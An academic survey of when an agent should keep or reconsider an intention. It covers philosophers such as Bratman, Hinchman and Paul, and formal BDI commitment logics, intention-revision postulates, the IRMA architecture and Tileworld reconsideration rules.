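| Broome's requirement | Losing an intention without reconsidering it or thinking it fulfilled or impossible | No |
| Ferrero's norm | Dropping an intention that still seems well founded, except for an equally well-supported alternative | No |
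| Bratman's 2012 norm | Dropping an intention while confident that its grounds are adequate | Yes |
| Altner's norm | Reconsidering because of something that would not have changed the original assessment | Yes, unless he has learned something of that kind |

A person can satisfy every norm in this table and still fail to do what she decided to do because, as Schwenkler argues, she can violate a decision without revising it.

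### Bratman's answer from self-governance

The practical benefits of planning only partly explain why a planner should keep a particular intention. In his later work, Bratman explains this by arguing that the student who switches governs his own life less fully than he could have.

Bratman begins with self-governance at a single time. A person governs herself when her own standpoint guides what she does and is coherent enough to make clear where she stands. To govern herself over time, she must govern herself in this way at each stage. Ulysses, who ties himself to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens, manages his own conduct, but he is not governing himself when they call.

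She must also connect what she does at different times. Bratman thinks these connections are the ones found in any planned activity. Today's plan refers back to yesterday's and forward to tomorrow's, and each step fills in details that earlier steps left open. The student acts on something he values whether he decides to stay with his mother or to fight, but if he decides to fight, he abandons the plan he had begun. He may keep a more general plan, such as to respect his duties of loyalty, just as a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law is still working towards her degree. Bratman accepts that this preserves some self-governance, but the student would have had more if he had stayed, because he would have kept both the general plan and the specific one.

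Bratman had argued earlier that these connections matter so much because the function of intentions is to settle questions over time. He now considers this argument inconclusive. Intentions may function only to settle a question for as long as the agent thinks that the reasons strongly favour her plan, and the student never thought that they strongly favoured hers.

Peter Stone (2019), a political scientist who reviewed Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* for *Metapsychology*, thinks the purpose of intentions is all the explanation anyone needs. If a man says he intends to become a lawyer but has no intention of going to law school, which he knows is necessary, one might ask whether he is joking. For Stone, an intention that brought no coherence to a person's actions would hardly be an intention, just as a bed nobody could sleep on would hardly be a bed. This is persuasive for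 means-end coherence, but less so for stability. If someone sleeps in a bed for a week and then exchanges it for another that is just as good, the first was still a bed, and in the same way the student really did intend to stay.

Bratman's new argument compares one person at different times with several people acting together. When two people carry a piano upstairs, each intends that they do so, and that the other's intention help bring it about. Each also tries to fit the details of her actions to the other's. Each one's intention depends on the other's persisting, both believe they will succeed if they persist, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

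Bratman finds a similar structure in a person who chooses a strategy in the morning for an interview that evening. In the morning she expects to carry it out through the intention she will have in the evening. In the evening she tries to follow the strategy and fills in the details to fit, and she would not have this intention if she had not formed it in the morning. She knows all this, and in a sense she is acting together with herself. The comparison is only partial, because what she does in the evening cannot affect what she did in the morning. Her case is closer to that of successive generations building a cathedral. According to Stanford News, Bratman also thinks the norm of stability may help explain why judges value precedent.

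Unlike McClennen, he does not suppose that the earlier and later selves strike a bargain. By the time the later self could break the bargain, the earlier self is no longer there to respond.

### Why a person might want to govern her own life

The comparison with acting together suggests what the student loses by switching, but it does not yet give him a reason to avoid the loss. To supply that reason, Bratman adds to the agent's standpoint the end of governing one's own life over time, which the agent cares about for its own sake.

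He introduces this end through a case of temptation. At dinner, the pianist prefers to have wine. If she refuses it, she acts against her present evaluation, and if she accepts it, she breaks with her plan. She does not clearly govern herself in either case. Yet refusing through willpower seems a central example of self-governance.

Bratman considers several other explanations of how she could refuse the wine and still govern herself. One, which he connects with work by Sarah Paul, is that she should bring her evaluation at dinner into line with her earlier and later ones. But at dinner she thinks those are mistaken, and this explanation would not help Sartre's student, whose evaluations never change. She might care about steadfastness as such, but that looks like mere tidiness. She might want her earlier sacrifices not to have been in vain, but she may not have made any. By contrast, Bratman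 thinks that governing her own life is worth wanting.

In the invented dinner figures, the pianist values the evening with wine at 12 and the evening without it at 10. If governing her own life over time adds more than 2 to the value of refusing, her standpoint as a whole now favours refusing, so she can refuse without acting against it. If it adds less than 2, the end Bratman proposes does not support refusing, because that end applies only if she can govern herself both at that moment and over time.

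Bratman argues that the goal of self-governance does not support drinking the toxin, though the same arithmetic might seem to recommend it. The man values drinking at 90 and not drinking at 100, so on that arithmetic he would drink if governing his own life added more than 10. For Bratman, the difference between the two cases does not depend on these weights. The man's plan extends to the time when he will look back on it, and he will then regret having drunk the toxin, so by drinking he would not be acting together with his later self.

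This end gives Sartre's student another reason to stay, but it does not settle the matter, because two options that are not comparable may remain so even when one gains a further reason in its favour. Bratman accepts this. He can say that by switching, the student loses something he has some reason to want, but not that, all things considered, he ought to have stayed. *Rational Planning Agency* therefore calls the resulting view a "modest plan conservatism".

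### An agent who does not care

Some people may not want to govern their lives over time. One example would be a woman who moves between towns and jobs whenever she feels like it. She has enough money, makes no promises and enjoys looking back on her life. She plans a day or two ahead, so she is a planning agent, but few of her plans last a week. Bratman's argument seems to give her no reason to change. In a 2014 paper, *Diachronic Incontinence is a Problem in Moral Philosophy*, Paul argues that Bratman has shown only that many planning agents have a reason to keep their intentions much of the time, not that all of them do.

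The notes to *Rational Planning Agency* indicate that Bratman would answer that any planning agent capable of governing herself over time is under rational pressure to have such self-governance as an end. In his account, having this end is itself part of governing oneself over time, so a norm that tracks the conditions of self-governance would also favour having the end. He does not derive the pressure simply from the value of self-governance, because there are more good things than anyone has time to pursue.

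The woman could ask why she should accept that norm. If she does not care about governing her life over time, learning that such governance requires her to care about it will not move her. Bratman's reply works better as an answer to another of his questions, whether planning agents would still accept their norms after reflecting on them. Someone who already cares about self-governance can reflect on her habit of keeping plans and find that it serves something she values. This does not show that a person who lacks that concern is irrational.

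Tenenbaum (2019), in *On self-governance over time*, raises more general doubts about whether any idea of self-governance over time can play the part Bratman gives it in a theory of rationality. He grants the corresponding argument for consistency at a single time. It is plausible to treat the two differently, because if a student intends at one moment both to stay with his mother and to leave her, it is unclear where he stands, and neither act could express his standpoint, whereas a student who switches has a clear standpoint on each day. Bratman also treats the two cases differently in one respect, since he thinks that people need to have self-governance as an end in order to govern themselves over time, but sees no direct argument that they need this to govern themselves at a moment.

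The student who switches once and loses nothing by it may therefore be making a mistake, but only if he wants to govern his own life over time. That desire would give him a reason to keep his plan even when switching does him no harm. Without it, the arguments so far leave him with only the ordinary reasons for staying and for going.

### Trusting an earlier decision

In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman asks how it can be rational, from a person's own point of view, to carry out an intention that she would have abandoned if she had deliberated again. This is puzzling because one would expect her present perspective, not an earlier one, to determine what is rational for her now. He does not think that she would be at fault for deliberating again and changing her mind.

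Hinchman's answer involves three perspectives on the same act. A person forms an intention, later acts on it, and then looks back. Hinchman compares forming the intention to telling a story in which the self who will act is a character and the self who will look back is the audience. She can form the intention only if she expects that audience to still find the story believable. The man with the toxin cannot expect this, because he would feel like an idiot for having followed through. Hinchman distinguishes this regret at having trusted an intention from disappointment at the act's results.

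Hinchman uses this distinction against Holton, who imagined a god who gives people the necessities of life only if they intend to endure pointless suffering later. Holton thought it would be rational in such a world to acquire a disposition to carry out these intentions without reconsidering them. Hinchman replies that each time, the agent could still see that he would have lost nothing by stopping to think and avoiding the suffering. Even if such cases were common, the agent would regret having followed through.

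Hinchman also thinks Bratman is wrong about whose regret matters. He imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents for the rest of her life. Before she joins, she plans to spend a week with them to show them she loves them. She knows she will permanently regret that week, but this does not make her plan any less rational. The audience for her story is an imagined later self who can still understand what she owed her parents, rather than the person she will become.

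In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, Hinchman distinguishes judging that one should do something from committing oneself to do it. A person must be able to defend her judgement to other people, but her commitment need only be one she can make sense of to herself from a later point of view. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman also rejects the idea, which he attributes to Bratman, that people must maintain their identity over time. For him the important question is whether what a person does over a period is coherent as a single action.

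The comparison with stories is less helpful in the case of Sartre's student, because a story about a young man who is torn between two loyalties and changes his mind is believable. People also differ in how much they think of their lives as stories, and Hinchman asks whether his own thesis has to hold for rational beings who care less about narrative.

Hinchman's idea of self-trust is more useful. On his account, a student who changes his mind once can still trust his new decision, and he need not have made any mistake. But after her tenth change of mind, Paula has little reason to expect that she will trust tonight's decision tomorrow, or that she will later be able to make sense of having trusted it. She may then no longer be able to commit to either course, even if she wants to.

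## Logics of keeping and revising intentions

Broome's list of proper ways to lose an intention includes reconsidering it, coming to believe that it is fulfilled, and coming to believe that it is impossible. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, put a similar list into a formal logic for artificial agents, and their strictest version leaves out reconsideration. Formalizing commitment forces a theorist to state exactly when an agent may give up an intention, so that others can work out what follows.

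### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque build intention out of what they call a persistent goal. An agent has *p* as a persistent goal if it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to be true later, and goes on wanting this until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, restates the last condition with an "until" operator, and in that form the definition is roughly:

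P-GOAL(*p*) = BEL(not *p*) ∧ GOAL(later *p*) ∧ [GOAL(later *p*) UNTIL (BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(never *p*))]

BEL marks what the agent believes and GOAL what it has chosen to pursue, while ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

Suppose a woman sets out across town to buy a cake for a friend's party. If the cake is a persistent goal, she may give up only once she has it or believes that she will never get it. She may not give up just because it starts to rain, or even because her friend cancels the party. A weaker version of the definition adds an escape condition, BEL(not *q*), to the list after UNTIL. The agent then holds the goal relative to some reason *q*, and may also drop it if she comes to believe that *q* is false. If *q* is "there is a party tonight", the woman may turn back when she learns that her friend has cancelled, but still not because of the rain.

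An intention to perform an action *a* is then a persistent goal of a special kind:

INTEND(*a*) = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS *a*)?; *a*))

The question mark stands for a test and the semicolon for "and then". The agent's goal is to have done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do it. This rules out accidents. If a man means to wake his neighbour but does so by accidentally dropping a plate, he has not done what he intended.

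Researchers cite this definition far more often than they use it. In their textbook on multiagent systems, Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the approach "the road to hell". According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020), none of the later logics of belief, desire and intention adopted the definition's four-step construction. Those logics instead treat intention as a basic notion, as Bratman does.

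### The dentist and the side-effect problem

A logic of intention should distinguish what an agent intends from the side effects she expects, but the obvious way of building one does not. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts. She does not intend the pain. She would look for another dentist if hers cancelled, but she would not seek pain some other way if the filling turned out to be painless.

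In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible, and her goals are whatever is true in all the worlds she has chosen to aim at. She can choose only from the worlds she considers possible, so everything she believes is also a goal. If a dental patient believes that her filling will hurt, the pain counts as one of her goals, and so does tomorrow's sunrise. Cohen and Levesque answered that the pain is not a persistent goal, because she would drop it as soon as she heard of painless fillings, and that she therefore does not intend it. This answer works only if she could stop believing that the filling must hurt.

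In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) wanted to explain how a dental patient can have a filling as a goal without also having the pain as a goal, however firmly she believes the filling will hurt. They represent each possible world as a tree whose branches are the courses of action still open to the agent. For each world the patient believes possible, her goal worlds must include a pruned version of it, but they may also include worlds that match nothing she believes possible. She can therefore have two goal worlds, one in which the filling hurts and one in which it does not. The filling is a goal because it occurs in both, while the pain is not a goal because it occurs in only one.

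The solution may allow too much. Suppose the patient also believes that nobody can fill her tooth unless she opens her mouth. The formula connecting the filling with the open mouth has the same form as the one connecting the filling with the pain, so the logic also allows her to intend the filling without intending to open her mouth. Once she is in the chair, this would violate means-end coherence. Rao and Georgeff's logic separates what an agent intends from what she merely expects, but it needs a further principle to separate means from side effects.

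The distinction also matters to anyone judging a system from outside. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), proposes numerical measures of agency and intention for agents that act under uncertainty, to help assign responsibility after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm. His method estimates intention from how an agent behaves, whereas the logics assume that a designer already knows what the agent intends.

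### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Because Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic notion, they can vary how long an agent keeps an intention. They describe three strategies. Let *p* be "the shopper has the cake", and let *I* abbreviate "she intends that, whatever happens, *p* will eventually be true". "Inevitable" means true on every branch from now on, "optional" means true on at least one, and ◇ means "eventually".

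| Commitment | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Blind | *I* → inevitable [*I* UNTIL BEL(*p*)] |
| Single-minded | *I* → inevitable [*I* UNTIL (BEL(*p*) ∨ not BEL(optional ◇*p*))] |
| Open-minded | *I* → inevitable [*I* UNTIL (BEL(*p*) ∨ not GOAL(optional ◇*p*))] |

A blind agent keeps her intention until she believes she has achieved it. A single-minded agent may also drop it when she no longer believes she can achieve it, and an open-minded agent may also drop it when it is no longer one of her goals. "Until" is weak here, so if the condition for dropping the intention never arises, the agent keeps it forever.

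| What the shopper learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She has the cake | May stop | May stop | May stop |
| The only bakery has burnt down | Carries on | Stops | Stops |
| Her friend has cancelled the party | Carries on | Carries on | Stops, if she no longer has the cake as a goal |
| The buses are on strike and she faces an hour's walk | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on, unless she no longer has the cake as a goal |

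Other axioms of the logic make the blind shopper stranger than she appears in the table. Whatever an agent intends must be among her goals, and she must believe that she can achieve her goals. The blind shopper intends to get the cake until she believes she has it, so until then she must also believe that she can get it. After the fire, she can satisfy the axioms only by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion that she can't. Similarly, the single-minded shopper must keep the cake as a goal after her friend cancels.

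Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent puts off an intention forever, so every intention ends at some point. A blind agent will therefore eventually believe that she has succeeded, because she can stop intending only when she believes this. So will a single-minded agent, provided that she believes success is possible until then, and an open-minded agent, provided that she keeps the goal. If their beliefs are also true, all of them succeed.

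A real shopper gains little from such a guarantee, since the axioms assume most of it. Rao and Georgeff point out that the result holds whether or not the agent acts on her intentions, and that it depends on conditions she cannot control. They therefore prove a more useful theorem, that a single-minded agent will also come to believe she has succeeded if she does only what she intends and does not lose her belief in eventual success by acting. They consider it reasonable to expect an agent's beliefs to last in this way in a world without surprises, but surprises cause most of the difficulty of keeping plans.

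### Commitment and irrationality

Singh thinks the idea of commitment includes some irrationality, because a committed agent keeps an intention even as circumstances get worse. In his example, someone committed to reaching the airport by six might hijack a bus. He still thinks commitment benefits, on the whole, agents who cannot think fast enough to work everything out afresh. Bratman's two-tier view also allows for this, but he adds a restriction that requires an agent to reconsider if a change is obviously worthwhile. The formulas for blind and single-minded commitment contain no such exception. The single-minded shopper who carries a cake home from a cancelled party is open to Smart's charge of rule worship.

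Singh objects that Cohen and Levesque's persistence condition is too strong. In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars, then realises that he does not want to do the training. He has not reached Mars and does not think it impossible, so under this condition he must keep his intention. The escape condition does not release him either, because his reason for going was to get into the history books as a pioneer, and he still wants that.

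One could relax the condition to let an agent drop an intention once it becomes too burdensome. Singh replies that the rule then amounts to "intend something as long as it is useful to do so". This is trivially true, and an agent who followed it would have to work out at every moment what was most useful, so her intentions would save her no deliberation. The open-minded formula has a related weakness. It allows Joe to stay at home if going to Mars is no longer one of his goals, but it doesn't specify when an unpleasant training programme should change his goals.

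Singh proposes to treat commitment as a budget. When an agent deliberates and adopts an intention, her commitment equals the benefit she expects from achieving it. Each action she takes for the sake of the intention uses up part of the commitment:

Commits(*p*, *c*) and an action for *p* costing *u* → afterwards, Commits(*p*, *c* − *u*)

An agent must deliberate again when every remaining step would use more than is left of her budget. Suppose reaching the airport is worth 50 to a traveller, so her budget starts at 50. Waiting for a taxi uses 5 and walking to a busier street uses 10. Hiring a car would use 40, but she has only 35 left, so she deliberates again. If reaching the airport is still worth 50 to her, she recommits and hires the car. What she has already used affects when she deliberates again but not what she then decides, so she does not commit the sunk-cost fallacy. However, she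 responds slowly to news, because the budget does not prompt her to reconsider if the trip loses half its value while she is waiting for the taxi.

Singh also derives the rule that an agent's commitment to a means cannot exceed her commitment to the end it serves, because every step towards the means is also a step towards the end and so draws on both budgets. Rao and Georgeff single out as particularly interesting an agent who is open-minded about her ends and single-minded about her means. If the shopper were like this and no longer cared about pleasing her friend, under their formulas she would still buy the cake. Singh's rule looks better here. Rao and Georgeff's combination makes sense only for an agent whose ends seldom change and who loses a lot of time reconsidering the means.

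### Storing beliefs and intentions together

The commitment formulas deal with one intention at a time, but dropping one often disrupts others. In 2009 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham suggested treating this as a database management problem. A planner decides what to do and passes its decisions to a store of beliefs and a store of intentions. The two stores must remain consistent with each other, so whenever a new belief or intention arrives, the system has to work out what else must change.

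The system must separate beliefs that depend on its plans from those that do not. Drew McDermott showed why in 1982 with a story about Dudley, who sees Nell tied to a railway track and plans to rescue her. He adds the plan's success to his beliefs, concludes that Nell is no longer in danger, and drops the plan as unnecessary. Nell is then in danger again, so he makes a new plan, and the cycle repeats. In the database approach, Dudley's "strong" beliefs concern what is possible whatever he does. His "weak" beliefs are what follows from the strong ones if he carries out his intentions. His belief that Nell will be safe is a weak one, and he plans from his strong beliefs, so it gives him no reason to drop the plan.

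Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham gave the first formal version in 2010. They called intentions and beliefs coherent if, in some possible future, the agent could start each intended action when its time came. Van Zee and colleagues, including Icard and Pacuit, later found this condition too weak. Their example is a household robot that can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both. In a future where the robot buys nothing, it has enough money for each purchase at the relevant time, so its intention to buy both counts as coherent with its beliefs.

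The 2020 version represents an intention as an action paired with a time, such as (buy food, 0), and allows at most one action at each time. It replaces the separate preconditions with a precondition for the whole sequence. If the robot intends *a* at time 1 and *b* at time 3, the intentions are coherent unless its strong beliefs rule out

◇₀ [pre(*a*, *x*, *b*) at time 1, for some action *x*]

Here ◇₀ means "possible as of time 0", and *x* fills the gap at time 2. The robot must not believe that it can't carry out the sequence, but it need not believe that it will be able to. It may therefore plan to cook for guests on the assumption that they will come, and give up the plan if it learns that they won't.

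Suppose the robot intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, but could pay for both only by robbing a bank at time 1. The two intentions are coherent, and the robot weakly believes that it will rob a bank, though it never intended to. Its designer can prevent this by giving it a strong belief that it will never rob a bank, or by removing robbery from its list of actions.

### Five postulates and a cancelled train

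When new information and a new intention arrive together, the agent first revises its strong beliefs, without regard to what it intends, so that it cannot believe something merely because its plans require it. It then revises its intentions according to five postulates:

- P1. The resulting intentions are coherent with the new beliefs.
- P2. The new intention goes in if it is coherent with the beliefs on its own, even if every old intention has to go.
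- P3. If the new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent adds it and keeps them all.
- P4. The agent adds nothing else.
- P5. The agent drops nothing that it could have kept without losing coherence.

Suppose a woman intends to post a parcel at nine, take the train at ten, and have lunch with her sister in the next town at twelve. She believes that the train and a bus are both running. She thinks that if she is wrong, most likely only the train is not running, and less likely neither is. At eight she learns that the railway has cancelled the train.

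She turns to the most plausible situation that fits the news, in which the bus is still running. Any set of intentions that includes the train is now incoherent, so by P1 she must drop the train. By P4 she cannot add any new intentions. She can still post the parcel and reach her sister by bus for lunch, so by P5 she must keep both intentions. This is the only result the postulates allow. If she then hears that the bus is off too, she must drop the lunch as well.

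| What she has learned | What she believes is running | What she intends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | Train and bus | Parcel, train, lunch |
| The train is off | Bus | Parcel, lunch |
| The bus is off too | Neither | Parcel |

After the first piece of news, she intends to have lunch in the next town but has no intention about how to get there. The logic allows this because its coherence condition is weaker than Bratman's means-end coherence. Her planner has to detect the gap and propose the bus, which P3 then adds without changing anything else. Van Zee and colleagues deliberately left goals out of the system, and they acknowledge that an agent with goals could replace a lost intention instead of discarding it.

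The postulates can allow more than one revision. Suppose the train is running after all, but she can afford only the postage or the fare. She could keep the intention to post the parcel, or keep the intentions to take the train and have lunch. Both choices satisfy P5, even though the first drops two intentions and the second drops one, because adding back any dropped intention would make her intentions incoherent. Van Zee and colleagues give an example of a complete revision method that gives priority to the earliest intentions. Under it, she would post the parcel at nine and not see her sister.

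The outcome can also depend on whether an agent considers several pieces of news together or one at a time. In another of their examples, someone intends to go to the dentist and then eat out. He learns that he cannot eat after the dentist, and also decides to see a film when he would have eaten. If he considers both together, P5 makes him keep the dentist and add the film. If he deals with the news about eating first, he may drop the dentist and keep the meal. The film then displaces the meal, and he is left without the dentist's appointment, although nothing conflicts with it any longer.

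### The representation theorem

The main result of the 2020 paper is a representation theorem. It shows that a method of revision satisfies the five postulates, together with six standard ones for belief, if and only if some plausibility ranking of possible situations and some selection function of the right kind produce it. When the agent receives new information, it moves to the most plausible situations that fit that information, and the selection function chooses which intentions to keep. The proof considers only what happens up to a fixed time, because there are then finitely many possibilities and a single formula can express everything the agent believes about them.

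The theorem is informative about beliefs, because it is not obvious that following six abstract rules amounts to ranking situations, as the woman did with the train and the bus. The result adapts an earlier theorem by Katsuno and Mendelzon. The theorem adds much less about intentions, because the five conditions that define a suitable selection function restate the five postulates. It guarantees that an agent who follows the rules is choosing among coherent sets of intentions, but it doesn't further restrict the choice between her parcel and her sister.

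P2 also gives the newest intention priority over all the others. Van Zee and colleagues begin their paper with a robot that goes out for beer, turns back to clean the house when someone else asks it to, and then leaves the cleaning when a third person asks it to clear snow from a car. The postulates allow this behavior if the robot accepts each request as a new intention. Van Zee and colleagues follow a convention in belief revision theory that a separate process decides whether to accept an input before revision begins. An intention's stability in their system therefore depends mostly on the planner, which the logic does not describe.

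### The missing cost of reconsidering

Neither the commitment formulas nor the postulates represent the act of reconsidering an intention. The carpenter who spends a third of each day reconsidering her plan for the table, and always keeps to it, misses her deadline. Yet she satisfies even the formula for blind commitment, because her intention never lapses. The formulas restrict when she may revise her plan, whereas Bratman's argument from limited time was mainly about how often she should reconsider it.

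The theatre-goer who hears about the string quartet presents the opposite difficulty. The news does not conflict with her plan to see the play, so the postulates give her no reason to change anything. If she thinks about the quartet and forms an intention to hear it, P2 requires adding that intention and P1 requires dropping the play, even if the quartet is only slightly better. Both outcomes are coherent, but whether she should have stopped to think depends on the expected gain and the effort involved, neither of which the logic represents.

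Rao and Georgeff (1991) add probabilities and payoffs to their logic in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, but this alone does not fill the gap. In their example, a politician named Phil is sure to keep his seat in the House of Representatives, which is worth 200 to him. Winning a Senate seat would be worth 300, and standing for the Senate and losing would be worth 100, so he should stand if his chance of winning is above one half. The model explains how he should form an intention once he has started to deliberate. The payoffs belong to the courses of action he is choosing between, and deliberating does not reduce them.

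Singh's system has a term for deliberating, but he does not analyse deliberation, and he counts only the costs of acting. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff mention that an agent could treat deliberation as another action it can choose. Deliberation would then have a cost like any other action, but the agent would also need a quick way to decide when to deliberate.

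## How a program can decide whether to reconsider

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), published a year after Bratman's book, describes a design for a program with a quick test of this kind. Later researchers called the design IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. Bratman and his two coauthors, researchers at SRI International, wanted to combine automated planning with decision theory. Planning researchers had ways of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, but their programs mostly assumed that the world would stay the same until the plan was ready. Decision theorists explained how to weigh options, but they took the list of options as given. A robot has to find options and weigh them, and the longer it takes, the more likely something will have changed before it acts.

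### The parts of IRMA

The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. The first of its several jobs is to mend a terminal with a faulty display. IRMA stores four kinds of information: the robot's beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes. A recipe is a belief about what an action would achieve under certain conditions, for example that a new picture tube will fix a dead screen. Rosie may have many recipes for mending displays without planning to use any.

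Suppose Rosie has adopted a plan to mend the display but has not settled how. The program then works as follows:

1. A means-end reasoner looks for gaps in the plan and proposes ways to fill them, such as replacing the tube. It can do this at any time, but it must do it before the plan becomes incoherent for lack of means.
2. An opportunity analyser proposes further options when the robot notices a change in its surroundings, which may be a chance to get something it wants or a threat to avoid.
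3. A compatibility filter checks each option against the plans Rosie has already adopted. Options that fit go on to deliberation.
4. An override checks the same options at the same time. If an option conflicts with Rosie's plans but meets one of the override's conditions, it goes on to deliberation anyway, and so does the intention it conflicts with.
5. Deliberation weighs the options that reach it and adds the result to Rosie's plans.

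The filter and the override save time only if they are much quicker than deliberation. A filter might compare only times and places, ruling out a job across town at three o'clock if Rosie plans to be at the terminal until four. Bratman and colleagues accept that a quick filter may be "leaky", letting through options that conflict with the robot's plans, or "clogged", blocking options that are compatible with them.

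### How an override can go wrong

Before setting off, Rosie decides to replace the tube and packs a new one. The table lists six things that might happen when Rosie arrives.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | It turns the contrast up and saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but the comparison took more time than it was worth |
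| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | It replaces the tube as planned, so the deliberation was wasted |
| A spare tube of another kind, worse than the one it brought | No | It loses nothing |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | It misses a worthwhile improvement |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up important jobs | No | It does well to carry on |

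A designer can reduce the time a program wastes on reconsidering only by risking more missed opportunities, and vice versa. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there might be an alternative to using one, even though this will waste time on some tubes that are too old to repair. If two kinds of tube hardly differ, Rosie should ignore the spare, although it will occasionally be worth having.

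A perfect override would let an option through only when the agent would adopt it after deliberating and the change would be worth the time spent deliberating. Bratman and colleagues think that no design can guarantee this, so an override can only be a quick, imperfect way to estimate what the agent would decide. The same is true of a person's habits of reconsideration.

The 1988 paper does not specify the override's conditions. Cariani complains that most later work either ignored the question or replaced it with a slightly different one. Michael Wooldridge's textbook account of BDI agents (programs that store beliefs, desires and intentions separately) omits the override.

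### Four rules in Tileworld

Martha Pollack, one of IRMA's designers, worked with Marc Ringuette on an early attempt to fill this gap. In 1990 they introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Obstacles block some squares, and holes appear and vanish while the agent is moving. They meant it as an abstract version of a robot that delivers messages around an office. Their agent could choose a hole by its points alone or by an estimate that also took distance into account:

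likely value = points ÷ (distance from agent to hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs)

For example, if a 5-point hole is six steps away and needs one tile, which is two steps from the hole, its likely value is 5 ÷ (6 + 4), or 0.5.

Four rules for reconsidering are easier to compare in a simpler version without tiles or obstacles, where the agent moves one square at a time in any direction, including diagonally, and scores when it reaches a hole. In this example, the agent is in the middle of a 21-by-21 grid, heading for a hole worth 6 points that is 5 steps away. It last deliberated four steps ago. When it deliberates, it picks the hole with the most points per step. Its current target offers 1.2 points per step when a new hole appears.

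**The points rule.** Pollack and Ringuette's agent reconsiders if

points of new hole − points of current hole > *v*

where the designer sets *v*. A very low *v* produces a cautious agent, which reconsiders whenever a new option appears. Let *v* be 3.

**The interval rule.** David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested agents that reconsider every *k* steps, whatever has happened. An agent is cautious if it reconsiders after every step (*k* = 1) and bold if it waits until it has finished its plan. If *k* is 4, an agent that has just taken its fourth step is due to reconsider.

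**The distance rule.** Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), proposed that the agent should keep its plan if

average distance ÷ number of new holes > distance to current hole

Here, the average distance from the agent to all the squares on the grid is 7. The agent estimates the number of new holes from how fast the world usually changes, rather than counting them. If a hole appears every four steps on average, it expects that one has appeared since it last deliberated. Since 7 ÷ 1 is more than 5, it carries on.

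**The feature rule.** Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider if, for at least one feature *i* that it can know almost for free,

value of new option on *i* − value of current option on *i* > threshold for *i*

An agent could compare holes by points and nearness, and reconsider if a new hole is worth over 3 points more than its current target or is over 2 steps nearer.

| New hole | Would deliberation choose it? | Points rule | Interval rule | Distance rule | Feature rule |
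| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 points, 2 steps away | Yes | Keep | Reconsider | Keep | Reconsider |
| 9 points, 3 steps away | Yes | Keep | Reconsider | Keep | Keep |
| 10 points, 10 steps away | No | Reconsider | Reconsider | Keep | Reconsider |
| 1 point, 1 step away | No | Keep | Reconsider | Keep | Reconsider |
| 3 points, 8 steps away | No | Keep | Reconsider | Keep | Keep |

The interval rule and the distance rule each give the same answer in every row because neither uses any information about the new hole. If *k* were 6, the interval rule would make the agent ignore all five holes for another two steps. Cariani objects that whether to reconsider should depend on how the agent and its surroundings have changed, and that the passage of time is a poor substitute for this. An agent on its way to a 7-point hole can ignore a 2-point hole but should perhaps think about a 9-point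 one. (He also dislikes the word "bold" for an agent that never reconsiders, since one might expect a bold agent to change its plans often, and he prefers "stubborn".)

The points rule takes into account the new hole's value but not its distance. A program using it therefore ignores a hole worth 8 points two steps away but stops to consider one worth 10 points at the edge of the grid.

### Reasoning about whether to reason

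The distance rule looks arbitrary until one sees what it is meant to estimate. Schut and Wooldridge took a model from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in which deliberating is one of the actions an agent can choose. At each moment the agent has a default action, which is the next step of its current plan. It deliberates only if

expected improvement in what it will do − cost of the time spent deliberating > 0

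An agent that fully calculated whether to reconsider could easily spend longer on the calculation than on deliberating, so Schut and Wooldridge used two rough estimates instead in Tileworld. The agent is more inclined to carry on when its target is near, and more inclined to deliberate when it expects many new holes to appear.

The position above shows how rough these estimates are. Suppose that deliberating takes as long as one step, and that a step is worth 1.2 points, the agent's earnings per step on the way to its present target. New holes appear on random squares and are equally likely to be worth anything from 1 to 10 points. If the agent has not yet looked at the new holes, it can expect to gain about 0.6 points by deliberating over one of them, just under 1.2 over two, and more than 1.6 over three. So it should carry on until it expects slightly more than two new holes. Under the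 distance rule it stops at 1.4, since 7 ÷ 1.4 is 5. The rule makes the agent reconsider somewhat too readily, but it is fairly accurate for a rule that takes only one division.

Cariani doubts that these are good estimates. He agrees that the agent's position and the number of new holes should matter, but thinks the holes' points and their distance from the agent should too. He also notes that the average distance is greater at the edge of the grid (about 13.5 in a corner of this one), so the agent is more likely to keep its plan there. That seems reasonable, because a new hole is likely to be further from an agent in a corner. His objection about points is also weaker against Schut and Wooldridge's own version of Tileworld, where every hole is worth 10 points and the agent always chooses the nearest.

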